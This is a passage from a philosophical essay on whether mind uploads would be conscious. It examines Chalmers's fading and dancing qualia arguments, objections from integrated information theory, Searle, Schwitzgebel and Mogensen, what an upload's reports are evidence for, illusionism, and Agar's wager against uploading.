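In Chalmers's version, the first chip takes in electrical and chemical signals from the neurons around it, computes what the old neuron would have done, and releases the right signals. Once two neighbours are chips, a digital link can replace the chemistry between them. If glial cells matter, he would replace them too. The conclusion also covers people who upload by destructive scanning and never go through these stages, because if experience depends only on organisation, it makes no difference how a machine came to have that organisation.

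Chalmers gives several reasons for the fourth step. If one neuron were decisive, a surgeon could make a whole field of experience disappear and return by switching between that neuron and its chip. Any particular tipping point would be arbitrary, and the fundamental laws we know of don't contain jumps like that. In his later essay on uploading, Chalmers adds that the surgeon could replace the decisive part in ten smaller stages. Either experience would fade across those stages or one of them would be decisive. If one were decisive, the surgeon could divide it again, and so on, until a person's entire experience depended on a tiny part of a single cell.

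For the fifth step, Chalmers imagines a man called Joe at a basketball game with about half his neurons replaced. A person with an ordinary brain would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear a roaring crowd and have a throbbing headache. If experience fades, Joe sees something like tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. But he raves about the colours and complains about the noise, and by any functional test he believes what he says. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but they respond less and stop making fine distinctions, whereas Joe can still tell apart every shade of red he could before.

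*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a weaker form of the argument, an induction in which replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so replacing all of them makes none. The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain from a heap also makes a negligible difference. Chalmers avoids this problem by allowing that experience might fade by degrees, then arguing separately that people partway through the replacement, such as Joe, are implausible. His argument therefore depends on how implausible Joe is.

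### Flipping a switch

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that an upload has some experience. The upload might see blue wherever the original saw red. Chalmers offers a second argument to rule this out, which he calls dancing qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience).

Suppose a silicon copy of a person sees blue where the person sees red, and someone turns the person into the copy a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must change the experience by enough to notice. Chalmers then imagines building the silicon circuit for that step and installing it in the person's head as a backup, with a switch that hands control from the neurons to the circuit and back. The person looks at an apple while someone flips the switch. The apple should turn from red to blue and back, but the rest of the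 brain receives the same signals either way, so the person notices nothing, even while concentrating on the colour. Chalmers finds this harder to accept than Joe's case because the change is large and the person is paying attention. He limits the replacement to about a tenth because swapping half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare.

The same switch also works against the idea that silicon has no experience at all. If that idea were true, the apple would go from vivid to faint and back. In 1995 Chalmers thought the switching argument was the more convincing of his two, but he has since come to prefer the fading version, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

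Chalmers also warns that if such changes could go unnoticed, they might already be happening to everyone, because the molecules in a brain change constantly while its neurons go on doing the same jobs. He sees function as the only principled basis for deciding which physical changes could alter experience. Integrated information theory (IIT) offers another basis, the way physical parts act on one another, which can stay the same as molecules are replaced. Biological naturalists can point to processes that living neurons maintain as their molecules change. The warning is therefore most serious for a theory that ties experience to the exact molecules.

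Someone could in principle carry out the switch experiment, but Chalmers acknowledges that we already know the subject would report a constant shade of red. He thinks this result would convince the subject and be hard for others to dispute. But the design guarantees this report whether or not the experience changes, so a critic who understood the design would learn nothing from the result.

The switch also can't be used with a circuit that runs much faster than a brain, because the circuit can't take turns with part of the brain unless it is slowed down. Chalmers admits that this leaves open whether a change of speed alone could change what a system feels, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could. The question matters for uploads in particular because they may run much faster than brains. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times as fast as a human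 brain.

### The simulated storm

Seth's comparison of a simulated brain with a simulated storm works only if experience, like wetness, depends on more than functional organisation. Chalmers grants that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a thing's parts are organised. He thinks the replacement argument shows that the same is true of experience, so this reply depends on that argument being sound.

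### Searle's patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient whose brain is gradually replaced with silicon. The patient's conscious experience shrinks while their outward behaviour stays the same, and they know this is happening. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees, the patient wants to cry out that everything is going dark, but hears their own voice say, outside their control, that there is a red object in front of them. Eventually the patient has no conscious experience left but continues to speak.

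Unlike Joe, this patient is right about their experience but can't act on it. Chalmers answers that the patient's panic couldn't be happening in the remaining neurons, because they receive the same signals and fire as before, and Searle would hardly say that it was happening in the chips. A change of thought from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie" would require a change in how the brain was working, which the thought experiment rules out.

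Chalmers's answer succeeds unless thoughts can occur independently of the brain, which Searle didn't believe. It removes one reason to fear gradual replacement, that patients would be conscious but unable to control what they say. Their experience could still shrink without their ever having a thought about it.

### Chips in the brain and a computer outside it

IIT's proponents can accept this kind of quiet shrinkage. A subject of experience on IIT is a complex, and Marshall and colleagues note that complexes never overlap. Suppose technicians first replace the neurons that handle vision with a computer outside the skull. The other neurons still act on one another and can form a large complex, but the computer's processors are outside it. They send it signals, as a camera might, but contribute no experience of their own. IIT therefore implies that the person loses visual experience while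 the rest of the brain carries on as though it had a working visual cortex.

Chalmers mentions that engineers could gradually replace neurons either with silicon circuits in the same places or with processes on a computer that exchanges signals with the brain. A functionalist has no reason to prefer either method, but on IIT the choice could determine whether the resulting system is conscious.

Each replacement chip acts on its neighbours through its own physical connections, so the causal structure of the brain may survive. IIT's proponents, who allow that neuromorphic hardware could have experience, might therefore agree with Chalmers that experience persists. But their answer would also depend on the structure inside the chips. The chip Chalmers describes is a small computer that converts its inputs to a digital signal, computes on that signal and converts the result back. If its components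 didn't qualify as a single larger unit under IIT's rules, the chip would leave a gap in the person's complex, even though the neurons on either side fired as before.

As a remote computer takes over the neurons' work, the brain's physical feedback loops disappear. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan specifies this process carefully because IIT depends on those loops. Tiny robots at each neuron send its inputs to the computer and pass on the result. Once the computer has replaced the neurons at both ends of a connection, the connection moves into software too. By the end, one machine does all the work, with the same bottlenecks that gave the 117-unit computer its low score.

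The radio link itself does no harm, because many of the loops could remain if each neuron had its own device outside the skull and the devices signalled directly to one another. A strict biological naturalist would see little difference between the two methods, because neither a chip nor a distant computer is alive.

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, uses the remote version to argue that IIT is vulnerable to both of Chalmers's arguments. He writes that IIT would give the half-replaced brain a Φ of zero, but Φ can't be zero while many neurons remain in place and affect one another. He also supposes that a person whose experience was fading would be aware of it but unable to say so, which has the same difficulty as Searle's patient. The objection is sounder without these two claims. IIT implies that moving some of a brain's work to another machine could take away a person's sight without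 the person or anyone else noticing, and its proponents have to accept this.

### Tononi's twin

Shanahan imagines performing the procedure on Tononi without telling him. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. He is then shown a scan of his head in which all the neurons are inactive. He can refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would give up the objection, because Tononi and Koch had called consciousness the one fact of which a person can be absolutely certain. The real Tononi would have to tell his twin that he was mistaken, and that there was no conscious subject there to be mistaken.

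The twin's reports are poor evidence, since he would make them whether or not he felt anything. To get around this, Shanahan next asks what people would be willing to undergo. In this case, a switch can return control to Tononi's own neurons, updated with whatever their digital replacements had learned. Torturers hurt the twin, who screams and begs, and then someone flips the switch. Tononi remembers the pain and complains about it, though according to IIT no one felt any. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before he returns. If IIT is true, Tononi would get the money without feeling any pain, but Shanahan suspects that even the theory's most dedicated supporter would refuse.

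He is probably right about that, but a refusal wouldn't show that IIT's supporters secretly reject their theory. Someone 95% sure of IIT who took the $10,000 would still be accepting a one in twenty chance of real torture. The case better shows how little confidence a sensible person would place in any theory of consciousness when being wrong would mean agony.

The point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Tononi doesn't learn that he is conscious by calculating his Φ, and his brain's high Φ doesn't help produce the words "I am conscious", because his twin's circuits produce them equally well. Shanahan contrasts this with an imaginary machine that can calculate the Φ of any system, including itself. If the machine were rebuilt from parts that gave it a low Φ, it would correctly report that it wasn't conscious. Human brains don't check themselves this way, so Shanahan sees no reason,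 on IIT's own terms, to accept Tononi's claim and dismiss his twin's.

IIT's proponents can reply, as they do to the unfolding argument, that the real Tononi has the experience he says he has and his twin has none. This explains who is right, but it makes the truth of Tononi's claim look like luck, since he would have said the same thing without any experience. Shanahan would keep the measurement of integration as a scientific tool and drop the claim to have discovered what consciousness is. He doesn't conclude that functionalism is true.

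### Being wrong about one's own experience

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a rational person who is paying attention can't be badly wrong about what they are experiencing. Anton's syndrome seems to be a counterexample. People with this condition are blind, usually after damage to the visual cortex, but insist that they can see. Chalmers thinks they probably have no visual experience, so they are wrong about whether they see at all. He replies that damage has impaired the way they form beliefs, and that someone in that state might equally believe he was Napoleon. Joe has no such impairment, since he reasons normally in conversation and doesn't invent excuses as patients who deny their blindness do.

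Ned Block, whom Mogensen cites, objects that Joe does have an impairment, because his introspection is failing completely. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because all his parts do their usual jobs. But the argument should itself establish that this is enough for healthy introspection.

Patients with Anton's syndrome differ from Joe in two ways, one favouring each side of the argument. They are wrong about the world as well as about their experience, so a doctor can expose the error by asking them to count fingers. Joe would always count correctly, and no case in medicine is like that. But Joe's error is easier to explain. The patients believe they can see although the normal signals are missing, whereas the parts of Joe's brain that judge his experience receive exactly the signals that used to accompany his experience of bright red. The syndrome therefore proves that conscious people can be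 this wrong about their experience, but not that people who reason normally can be.

Schwitzgebel focuses on Joe's misleading signals. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), he argued that if the signals returning to the front of the brain are exactly the same, introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), he compares the switch to a device that turns the light from a red tree green before it reaches the viewer. Even someone with excellent eyesight would call the tree green, and nobody would think this strange.

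He also questions whether the argument can persuade its intended audience, people who don't yet know whether a silicon copy has experience and so don't trust its claim that it does. To accept the argument, they must trust Joe, who says the same things as the copy for the same reasons and whose brain is partly made of the same parts. They could extend their trust in ordinary people forwards along the series to Joe, or extend their distrust of the copy backwards to him. Chalmers's observation that people are normally reliable about their experience can't settle which they should do, because everyone he has observed had an ordinary brain.

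This seems to be the most damaging criticism of the fifth step. It shows that Joe's confident reports carry much less weight than they would if he had an ordinary brain, though not that fading happens or is even likely. Chalmers therefore needs some further reason to believe the reports. Schwitzgebel allows that simplicity might be one, since it is more elegant if everyone in the series is conscious and correct. But someone who suspects that experience depends on biology already suspects that nature is inelegant in this respect.

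### Whether experience must fade or vanish

Mogensen tries to resist the argument without saying that anyone is wrong about their experience. He asks the reader to imagine a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it becomes unclear whether the statue still counts as a bronze, though it remains a statue of Aristotle throughout.

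He suggests that Joe's experience could be like the statue. Suppose that seeing the game is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be brain activity. Replacing neurons preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the pattern is still in a brain. Joe never has a dim experience that he mistakes for a vivid one. Either he has the full experience or he has none, and in the middle of the series there is no fact about which. Chalmers's assumption about rational people then survives, because nobody who definitely has an experience is wrong about it.

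The proposal needs two assumptions that many philosophers reject. The first is that there can be borderline cases of experience, which Chalmers and others find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that what counts as a brain is obviously vague, so biological naturalists have every reason to expect borderline cases. The second assumption is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Without holism, replacing only Joe's visual neurons would remove his visual experience and leave the rest definitely present, and he would be mistaken about his experience. Chalmers is sympathetic to holism, so he cannot easily object to this assumption. People who reject holism often do so because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for seeing. But Mogensen points out that people might not be able to report such activity, in which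 case even healthy people could have experience that they fail to notice.

Biological naturalists can give this reply, but IIT's proponents can't, since they hold that every complex has definite borders. They can instead dispute the fourth step. IIT picks out the group of units with the highest integrated information, φs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's whole cortex scores 5.0 and a part of it scores 4.9. If replacing neurons outside that part lowers the whole to 4.8, the part now has the highest score, and the border of the person's experience jumps inwards in a single step. Chalmers argues that laws in which everything depends smoothly on everything else can't add up to an abrupt change, but a rule that selects the highest score can produce one.

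The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez offered another route to abrupt loss in 2024, which Mogensen discusses. They let H stand for the vividness of experience and let L vary with the number of active neurons, and suppose that H changes at the rate

LH + H³ − H⁵

When L is a little below zero, H can rest at a high value or at zero. The high resting value shrinks as L falls, reaching about 0.71 when L is −0.25. If any more neurons are lost, that resting value disappears and H slides to zero. A surgeon could therefore remove neurons one at a time without the patient ever settling into a very faint experience. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys this equation, and that H still passes through every intermediate value on the way down. The model does at least show that gradual surgery needn't produce a lasting person like Joe at every level of dimness.

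Mogensen defends abrupt loss with an analogy in which someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until there is no sentence left. An experience might weaken in the same way, with what it represents unchanged until it is gone. The analogy makes a sudden end easier to imagine, but it gives no evidence that experiences weaken like this.

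### Neurons that no chip could copy

The argument assumes that artificial parts can do what neurons do. Cao doubts this, and not only because of the problem of detecting nitric oxide. Campero and colleagues report that she also thinks a replacement's responses would have to depend on its own history, and that it would have to keep altering its own connections. The laws of nature, not just current engineering, may prevent silicon from doing all this. Searle had similarly suggested that the silicon might slowly paralyse the patient.

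Chalmers answers that if no silicon part can do a neuron's job, no silicon functional isomorph can exist, and his principle covers only functional isomorphs. This defends the principle but makes the argument less useful to anyone considering uploading. An emulation that only approximates a brain isn't strictly an isomorph of it, so organisational invariance doesn't imply anything about what the emulation feels. Steps four and five may still apply if the emulation's errors are no larger than the brain's ordinary noise, because it is hard to believe that experience would survive the noise but not the errors. This reasoning doesn't cover a cruder emulation that reproduces a person's behaviour but leaves out much of the brain's chemistry.

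### What it costs to deny the conclusion

Chalmers never claimed to have a proof. He wrote that an opponent can go on believing that isomorphs lack experience, but that "the cost is higher than one might have expected". For IIT's proponents, this means accepting that a person could lose their visual experience to a remote computer and never suspect it. Biological naturalists must accept either that or the two assumptions in Mogensen's reply.

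The argument also has a counterintuitive consequence for functionalists. Chalmers describes a surgeon replacing the neurons with tiny people who each do one neuron's job. These people gradually take over one another's work, keeping written records of the neurons' states, until one person does everything with a pile of paper. By the same reasoning, this system would have the original's experience, though the person doing the paperwork wouldn't share it. Chalmers accepts this result for a system that closely resembles Searle's Chinese room. Someone who is certain that a system made of a person and a pile of paper can't have a headache may instead conclude that one of the argument's steps is false.

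Rejecting the argument is hard for someone who thinks that a clear-headed person can't be wrong about whether they are in pain. It is easier for someone who already thinks unconscious uploads are possible, because they have accepted that a system can complain of a headache and have none. Schwitzgebel rejects the argument but still believes, for a different reason, that silicon copies of people would probably be conscious. He thinks the universe probably contains many intelligent species built from very different materials, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans were among the few made of a material that can support consciousness.

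## Why uploads would report experience and the loss could go unnoticed

An upload would speak about its experience as confidently as the person it came from. Suppose a friend shows a newly uploaded woman a red cup and asks what she can see and whether she still feels like herself. The upload answers, "I can see the red cup and it feels like me."

### From the eye to the mouth

If the friend had asked the living Maria, her answer would have come about roughly like this:

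1. Light from the cup reaches her retinas, where the cone cells most sensitive to long wavelengths respond more strongly than the others.
2. The optic nerves carry signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, which passes them to the visual cortex at the back of the head. Cells there and further forward respond to the cup's edges, colour and shape.
3. This activity triggers what she has learned about cups, including the word. The question about herself triggers memories, a mood and a sense of her own body, and nothing in them clashes with what she expects.
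4. Language areas, which in most people lie on the left side of the brain, assemble a sentence.
5. The motor cortex sends commands to the muscles of her chest, throat, tongue and lips.

As Chalmers describes it, an upload goes through corresponding stages, from artificial eyes and optic nerves, through computational versions of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual cortex and later areas, to a physical or virtual action. A neuron fires because of its own state and the signals that reach it. If every model neuron responds to its inputs as the original would have, it sends the right signals to the next one, and so on until the artificial mouth moves. Real neurons are noisy, so the upload might say "mug" instead of "cup", but Maria might have said that too.

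Functionalists think that an experience of red accompanies the processing that leads to the report "I see red", both in the living brain and in the upload. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) and biological naturalism think that, if the upload runs on an ordinary computer, only the living brain has the experience. Both sides can expect the upload to give the same report as the living person.

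On some views, experience affects neurons in ways that a purely physical model would leave out. Chalmers (2018) includes these "interactionist" views among the possible explanations of what people say about consciousness. If one of them were true, an emulation built only from the physical properties of neurons would come to behave differently from Maria, and her friends would notice. The loss of experience could go unnoticed only if the brain's physical workings are enough to explain what people say about experience.

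### What the answer is evidence for

A report is evidence for a claim if the report is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds of experience after the report = odds before × P(report | experience) / P(report | no experience)

An emulation known to be accurate is equally likely to report experience whether or not it has any, so its report isn't evidence either way. Someone who thought the upload had a 30% chance of having experience before it spoke should think the same afterwards. Hearing from a billion uploads wouldn't change this, because each report leaves the odds the same.

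In practice nobody would be sure that an emulation was accurate, so a convincing answer from the upload would be some evidence of experience. Suppose an observer gives functionalism a 60% chance of being true and the emulation a 50% chance of having copied the right organisation. If the observer expects experience only when both are true, its probability is 30%. After the upload behaves exactly like Maria for months, the observer raises the second figure to 90%, and the probability of experience rises to 54%. Such behaviour can never raise the probability above 60%, because it is not evidence about whether functionalism is true.

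A language model trained on Maria's letters might also produce the sentence about the cup. Schwitzgebel compares such systems to the viceroy butterfly, whose wings look like the toxic monarch's because the resemblance keeps predators away. Someone who knows this can't infer from the wings that a viceroy is toxic, though it may be. He argues that people likewise can't infer experience from humanlike text that a system produces because it was trained to imitate human writing. An emulation's sentences are better evidence of experience, since it produces them by reproducing the processes that produced them in Maria.

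That advantage could shrink during development. If an early version complained that colours looked washed out, engineers would treat the complaint as a fault and adjust the model until it stopped. They might be right, because they could have copied the visual cortex badly. But if they tune a model until it stops complaining, its lack of complaints is no longer good evidence that they copied the brain correctly.

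### The upload's beliefs

Maria's upload wouldn't be lying when it reported experience. A liar says something they don't believe, but in an accurate emulation, whatever functions as a belief agrees with the words. The upload would also act accordingly, for instance by asking for an anaesthetic before a repair to its robot body.

Philosophers disagree about whether a system without experience can believe anything. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel allows two descriptions of a silicon copy that wrongly reports experience. Either it introspects and gets the answer wrong, or it isn't introspecting, because it has no experience to examine. Under both descriptions, the copy doesn't know that its report is false.

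As in Joe's case, introspection can't detect a loss in the visual area if it receives the same signals from there as before. If the experience instead depends on the part of the brain that introspects, replacing that part might change or remove the experience, but the new part would still register red and pass this on. A full upload replaces both parts, so neither could reveal a loss.

An unconscious upload would have no experiences, including the experience of seeing darkness. If someone put a cup in front of it and asked what it could see, it would still describe the cup.

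The upload has Maria's memories of how red looked before the scan, and it could try to compare them with what it sees now. It would recall the colour by reactivating a stored pattern using the same emulated neurons that respond to the cup, so it would find a match. Similarly, if a ruler and a table had shrunk by the same proportion overnight, measuring the table would reveal no change. If the biological Maria were still alive, she and the upload could compare descriptions, but they would agree, and neither could examine the other's experience directly.

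An upload might still come to doubt its experience if it read about integrated information theory, learned that it was running on an ordinary processor and concluded that it felt nothing. Shanahan gives Tononi's twin this choice, among others, in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. The upload would more probably reject the theory. Someone who had doubted that uploads feel, but uploaded anyway to escape a fatal illness, would probably say afterwards that they had been wrong. Former sceptics would be unusually persuasive, but their testimony would be no better as evidence than anyone else's.

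### Friends, relatives and public opinion

Maria's friends would meet someone who laughed at the same jokes and remembered their birthdays. Chalmers predicts that partial uploading will convince most people that uploading preserves consciousness. Once their relatives have had some neurons replaced and are behaving normally, he writes, few people will seriously think they lack consciousness, and the same will happen as more neurons are replaced. He accepts that it is logically possible for the process to turn everyone into zombies, but expects this idea to seem like the idea that people of other ethnicities or genders are zombies.

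This is a plausible prediction about what people will believe, but the comparison with ethnicity and gender gives little reason to think they will be right. People of different ethnicities and genders have the same kind of living brain, so functionalism, IIT and biological naturalism all imply that they all have experience. These theories differ on whether uploads do. A sceptic about uploads could therefore point to a physical difference that a serious theory treats as important, even if most people considered the doubt bigoted.

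Caplan expects much less sympathy for ems. In *Robin's Turing Test*, a post on Bet On It, he predicts that people would treat them worse than non-human mammals and more like characters in a video game. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that something that looks human is a machine inside. Those episodes show what scriptwriters found believable, so they are weak evidence of how people would treat an upload of their own mother.

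Chalmers and Caplan may each be right about different circumstances. Chalmers describes relatives who change gradually, while Hanson's ems would often be strangers, copied in large numbers to do a job. Gradual uploading would therefore make it easier for a whole population to upload without serious opposition.

Interests would also influence opinion. Schwitzgebel expects society to settle disputes about conscious AI before scientists do, an outcome he calls the "social semi-solution". People who love an AI companion will prefer theories on which it is conscious, people who exploit AI systems will prefer the opposite, and research funding will follow the funders' inclinations. People might reach a stable agreement, by negotiation or decree, and later believe that they had known the truth all along.

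He is writing about AI in general, but the same pressures would apply to uploads, and the pressure to believe they are conscious would probably be stronger. A widower who talks every evening to an upload of his wife has a strong reason to believe she is still there, and so does the company that sold them the procedure. Employers who delete copies at the end of a shift would have a reason to believe the opposite, but the uploads themselves would argue against them, vote if they could, and pay for research.

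The fate of the remaining sceptics is a matter of inference. Most would decline to upload, so they would grow old and die while uploads kept running and perhaps copied themselves. Some would change their minds when they became ill or when everyone they loved had uploaded. Destructive uploading can't be reversed, so even a small rate of conversion would steadily reduce the sceptics' numbers. They would also hear more and more uploads say that they were still conscious, and none say that the procedure had ended their experience. A community with many children and a firm rule against uploading could resist these pressures for a long time. Without one, the last people to refuse might die as a small minority whose worry seemed old-fashioned to most others.

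Emulated philosophers would still write papers about whether emulations are conscious, because their originals had been interested in the question. Some might suspect that human experience had ended, but they would have no observation to confirm it.

### Diaries, films and duck calls

In an August 2016 Econlib post, Caplan argues that behaviour can't show that AIs, including ems, have experience. He starts from the problem of other minds. Each of us observes our own thoughts and feelings by introspection, but we can only infer other people's. The inference needs care because many things suggest thoughts and feelings but have none. A diary may contain sentences about grief and hope, but nothing written in it would convince a reader that the book was conscious. The same is true of films and tape recordings, and of things that respond to what people do, such as video games or novels in which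 the reader chooses what happens next.

Caplan adds that complexity of expression is also a poor guide to consciousness. *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than most people do, and a mouse expresses far simpler ones, yet we take the mouse to be conscious and not the book. Silence is weak evidence against consciousness, since a monk's vow never to speak would not make us doubt that he was conscious. Caplan concludes that people who judge a machine by whether it acts as if it has feelings are using the rule that whatever quacks like a duck is a duck, even though the world is already full of duck calls.

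This argument refutes the simple rule, but it doesn't show that uploads lack experience. A diary records what its writer's brain produced, whereas an emulation contains a working model of the processes that produced it. Maria's upload can therefore answer a question she never considered, working out the answer as she would have. Several of Caplan's readers made this reply, including Tom Davies, who wrote that nobody thinks books are conscious, since they don't closely mimic conscious things, and that he believes emulations will be conscious because they will process information exactly as he does.

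Another reader, Matt Skene, replied with Ned Block's thought experiment in which everyone in China pushes buttons in response to radio signals, together copying the activity of a brain's synapses. Skene thinks this would reproduce the brain's activity without creating anything remotely likely to have emotions. An emulation avoids Caplan's comparison with diaries because it shares our processes. But sharing them is enough for experience only if experience depends on the processes and not on what carries them out, which is what functionalists and their critics disagree about.

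Hanson thinks Caplan's position depends on an arbitrary preference for certain materials. In a comment on Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), he accuses Caplan of believing that only creatures made of many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen) are conscious or have moral value. He calls this "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". Such a theory would be bizarre, but few opponents of uploading hold it. IIT's proponents care how parts act on one another, whatever the parts are made of, and Seth doesn't insist on carbon. Hanson's objection applies only to people who reject uploads because of their material and can't say what the material contributes.

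### Why our own reports count as evidence

The reply to Caplan creates a difficulty for anyone who still thinks that uploads lack experience. If the processes behind Maria's sentence can run in a computer without any experience, then experience seems unnecessary to explain the sentence. Similar processes presumably explain why living people say that they see red. So it is unclear why a living person's report should be evidence of experience when an upload's is not.

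Chalmers discusses this puzzle as part of the meta-problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why people say they are conscious and that consciousness is hard to explain. He argues that whatever mechanism gives rise to consciousness should play a central role in producing our judgments about it. It would be very strange if people talked about their experience for reasons unconnected with what produces it.

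He then applies this requirement to IIT. Like Shanahan with Tononi's twin, he points out that a system with high integrated information and a simulation of it would make the same reports. He also sees no reason why a system with strongly integrated senses should be more likely to report experience than one with weakly integrated senses. Integration does not seem to explain the reports, and he takes this as some reason to doubt that it is the basis of consciousness. Biological theories face the same challenge if they allow that a silicon duplicate of a person could lack experience.

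Functionalist theories explain reports of experience better, but not completely. On global workspace theory, people can report information only if the brain has broadcast it widely, so the basis of consciousness contributes to the reports. But that doesn't explain why people find consciousness puzzling. Functionalists who think words like "pain" simply mean certain functional states have a particular difficulty, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1970. If that were all the words meant, it would be a mystery why the problem of other minds had ever bothered anyone.

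IIT also implies that a person could lose her visual experience to a remote computer without noticing. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) argues that the theory's proponents can't simply call such results counterintuitive but true.

Accepting the result would be a particular problem for IIT, because its axioms come from what people can tell about their own experience, for example that it is unified and has definite borders. If a clear-headed person could lose her sight without noticing, it becomes harder to trust anyone's introspection about such general features. IIT's proponents can answer that they rely only on introspection in healthy, unaltered brains. They would then have to explain why introspection is reliable in those brains when the processes behind it would produce the same judgments without experience.

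### The illusionist answer

Illusionists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, think the puzzle arises from a mistake. In their view, the brain builds simplified models of its own activity, which represent some of that activity as having special inner qualities, such as the redness of the cup. The models are useful but inaccurate, because nothing has those qualities. They lead people to sincerely report the qualities, and an accurate emulation would contain the same models and make the same reports. Illusionists therefore don't have to explain why Maria was right and her upload is wrong, since they think both are mistaken.

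If illusionists are right, mass uploading would not end experience in the sense that worries its critics, because such experience never existed. Chalmers distinguishes this strong illusionism from a weaker version, which holds that consciousness exists but is really something like perception or attention, and that only some of our intuitions about it are false. An accurate upload would perceive and attend as its original did, so on the weaker version too it would normally have everything Maria had.

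The obvious objection to illusionism is that people feel pain. Someone with a toothache may be surer of the ache than of any philosophical argument. Illusionists can reply that a misleading model would make people feel just as sure. They also don't deny the damage to the tooth, the distress or the urge to make it stop. An accurate emulation of a person with a toothache would have counterparts of the distress and the urge. An illusionist could therefore think that mistreating uploads is wrong and that nothing of value is lost when someone becomes one.

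Schwitzgebel suspects that the dispute is mostly verbal. He thinks illusionists reject a concept of experience that includes something dubious, such as being immaterial or perfectly open to introspection. We can also pick out experience by examples, such as the sting of a pinch or the look of a page, without these additions. If he is right, illusionism removes less of the worry about uploading than it seems to, because everyone could agree that stings exist and still disagree about whether a sting is a pattern of processing that an upload would share or a biological state that it would lack.

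### How IIT and biological naturalism can respond

Biological naturalists can reply that a report is evidence of whatever causes it. A kitchen smoke alarm is evidence of smoke because smoke sets it off, and it would be just as reliable if someone ran a similar alarm from a timer. In the same way, experience could be the biological process that produces the report in a living brain, while a different process produces the same report in an upload. Chalmers calls this kind of view "realizationism" and is attracted to a version of it.

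The view explains how a living person could be right and an upload wrong for systematic reasons. It doesn't show that experience produces the report in living people. People can check a smoke alarm by looking for smoke, but every known way to check for experience eventually relies on reports. Chalmers also worries that the structure of the processes may seem to explain our intuitions even without consciousness, which would leave experience with too small a role.

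This answer is harder for IIT's proponents to use, and Chalmers finds it far from obvious how a high Φ causes reports. They could say that Φ measures how neurons act on one another, so it is not a separate ingredient in the brain, and that those actions produce the reports. But the reports depend on which neurons fire and when, and according to IIT a computer could reproduce that pattern with almost no integration.

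IIT's proponents can also repeat their answer to the unfolding argument, that conscious people have their own experience as evidence for their reports. A comparison with dreaming makes this more plausible. Dreamers often believe they are awake, but a person who is awake can still know it. Likewise, an unconscious upload's false belief wouldn't prevent Maria from knowing that she had seen red.

This protects each conscious person's knowledge of their own experience, but it can't help a friend decide whether to believe the upload, which would make the same claim with the same conviction. It also doesn't explain why people's words match their experience. Albantakis thinks future work needs to focus on how theories link experience to report.

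Our reports of experience might match our experience partly by luck. On a view Chalmers calls correlationism, experience accompanies the brain processes behind our reports without causing them, and the reports are true because the laws of nature happen to connect the two. He thinks supporters would need to find a deeper principle that makes the connection more than a coincidence.

Even without such a principle, supporters of either theory could say that human reports have been reliable so far and that uploading would change this. Everyone whose reports we have learned to trust had a living brain. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a traveller who sees what looks like a barn. The traveller can normally conclude that it is a barn, but not if a film studio has been putting up barn fronts nearby. Similarly, once uploads were common, a voice on the telephone describing a red cup would be good evidence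 of experience only if the listener knew what kind of system was speaking or knew that functionalism was true.

The puzzle about reports probably can't decide between the theories. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues against Chalmers's hope that explaining the reports will help explain why there is experience at all. He thinks each main position can give its own account of why people say what they say, and we have no way to tell which is correct. The puzzle does somewhat favour functionalism and illusionism, because their supporters can explain Maria's report and her upload's in the same way. But someone who already has good grounds for tying experience to living tissue or physical integration could reasonably accept the less tidy explanation.

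## Weighing the risk, for one person and for humanity

An upload would report being conscious whether or not it was, so people may have to choose whether to upload without knowing which theory of consciousness is true. They can still weigh what they would gain if uploads are conscious against what they would lose if uploads aren't. Nicholas Agar thinks this comparison makes uploading irrational even for people who expect it to work.

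### Searle's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, treats the dispute over whether computers can be conscious as a bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to replace more and more of their brains with electronics until they have uploaded completely, but Searle's Chinese room argument implies that an upload would have no mind. Agar claims only that Searle might be right. He also assumes that the procedure destroys the original brain, so nobody can go back to their old life.

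| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is the same person | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Stay biological | The person lives, with enhancements that leave the brain intact, but misses greater ones | The person lives, with the same enhancements, and avoids death |
| Upload | The person lives longer, free of disease and with a much greater intellect | The person is dead, and a machine that feels nothing takes their place |

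Agar imagines someone who is 80% confident that Kurzweil is right. That person could defend Kurzweil vigorously in a debate, but Agar thinks a 20% chance of death, or even a smaller one, is enough to make uploading irrational.

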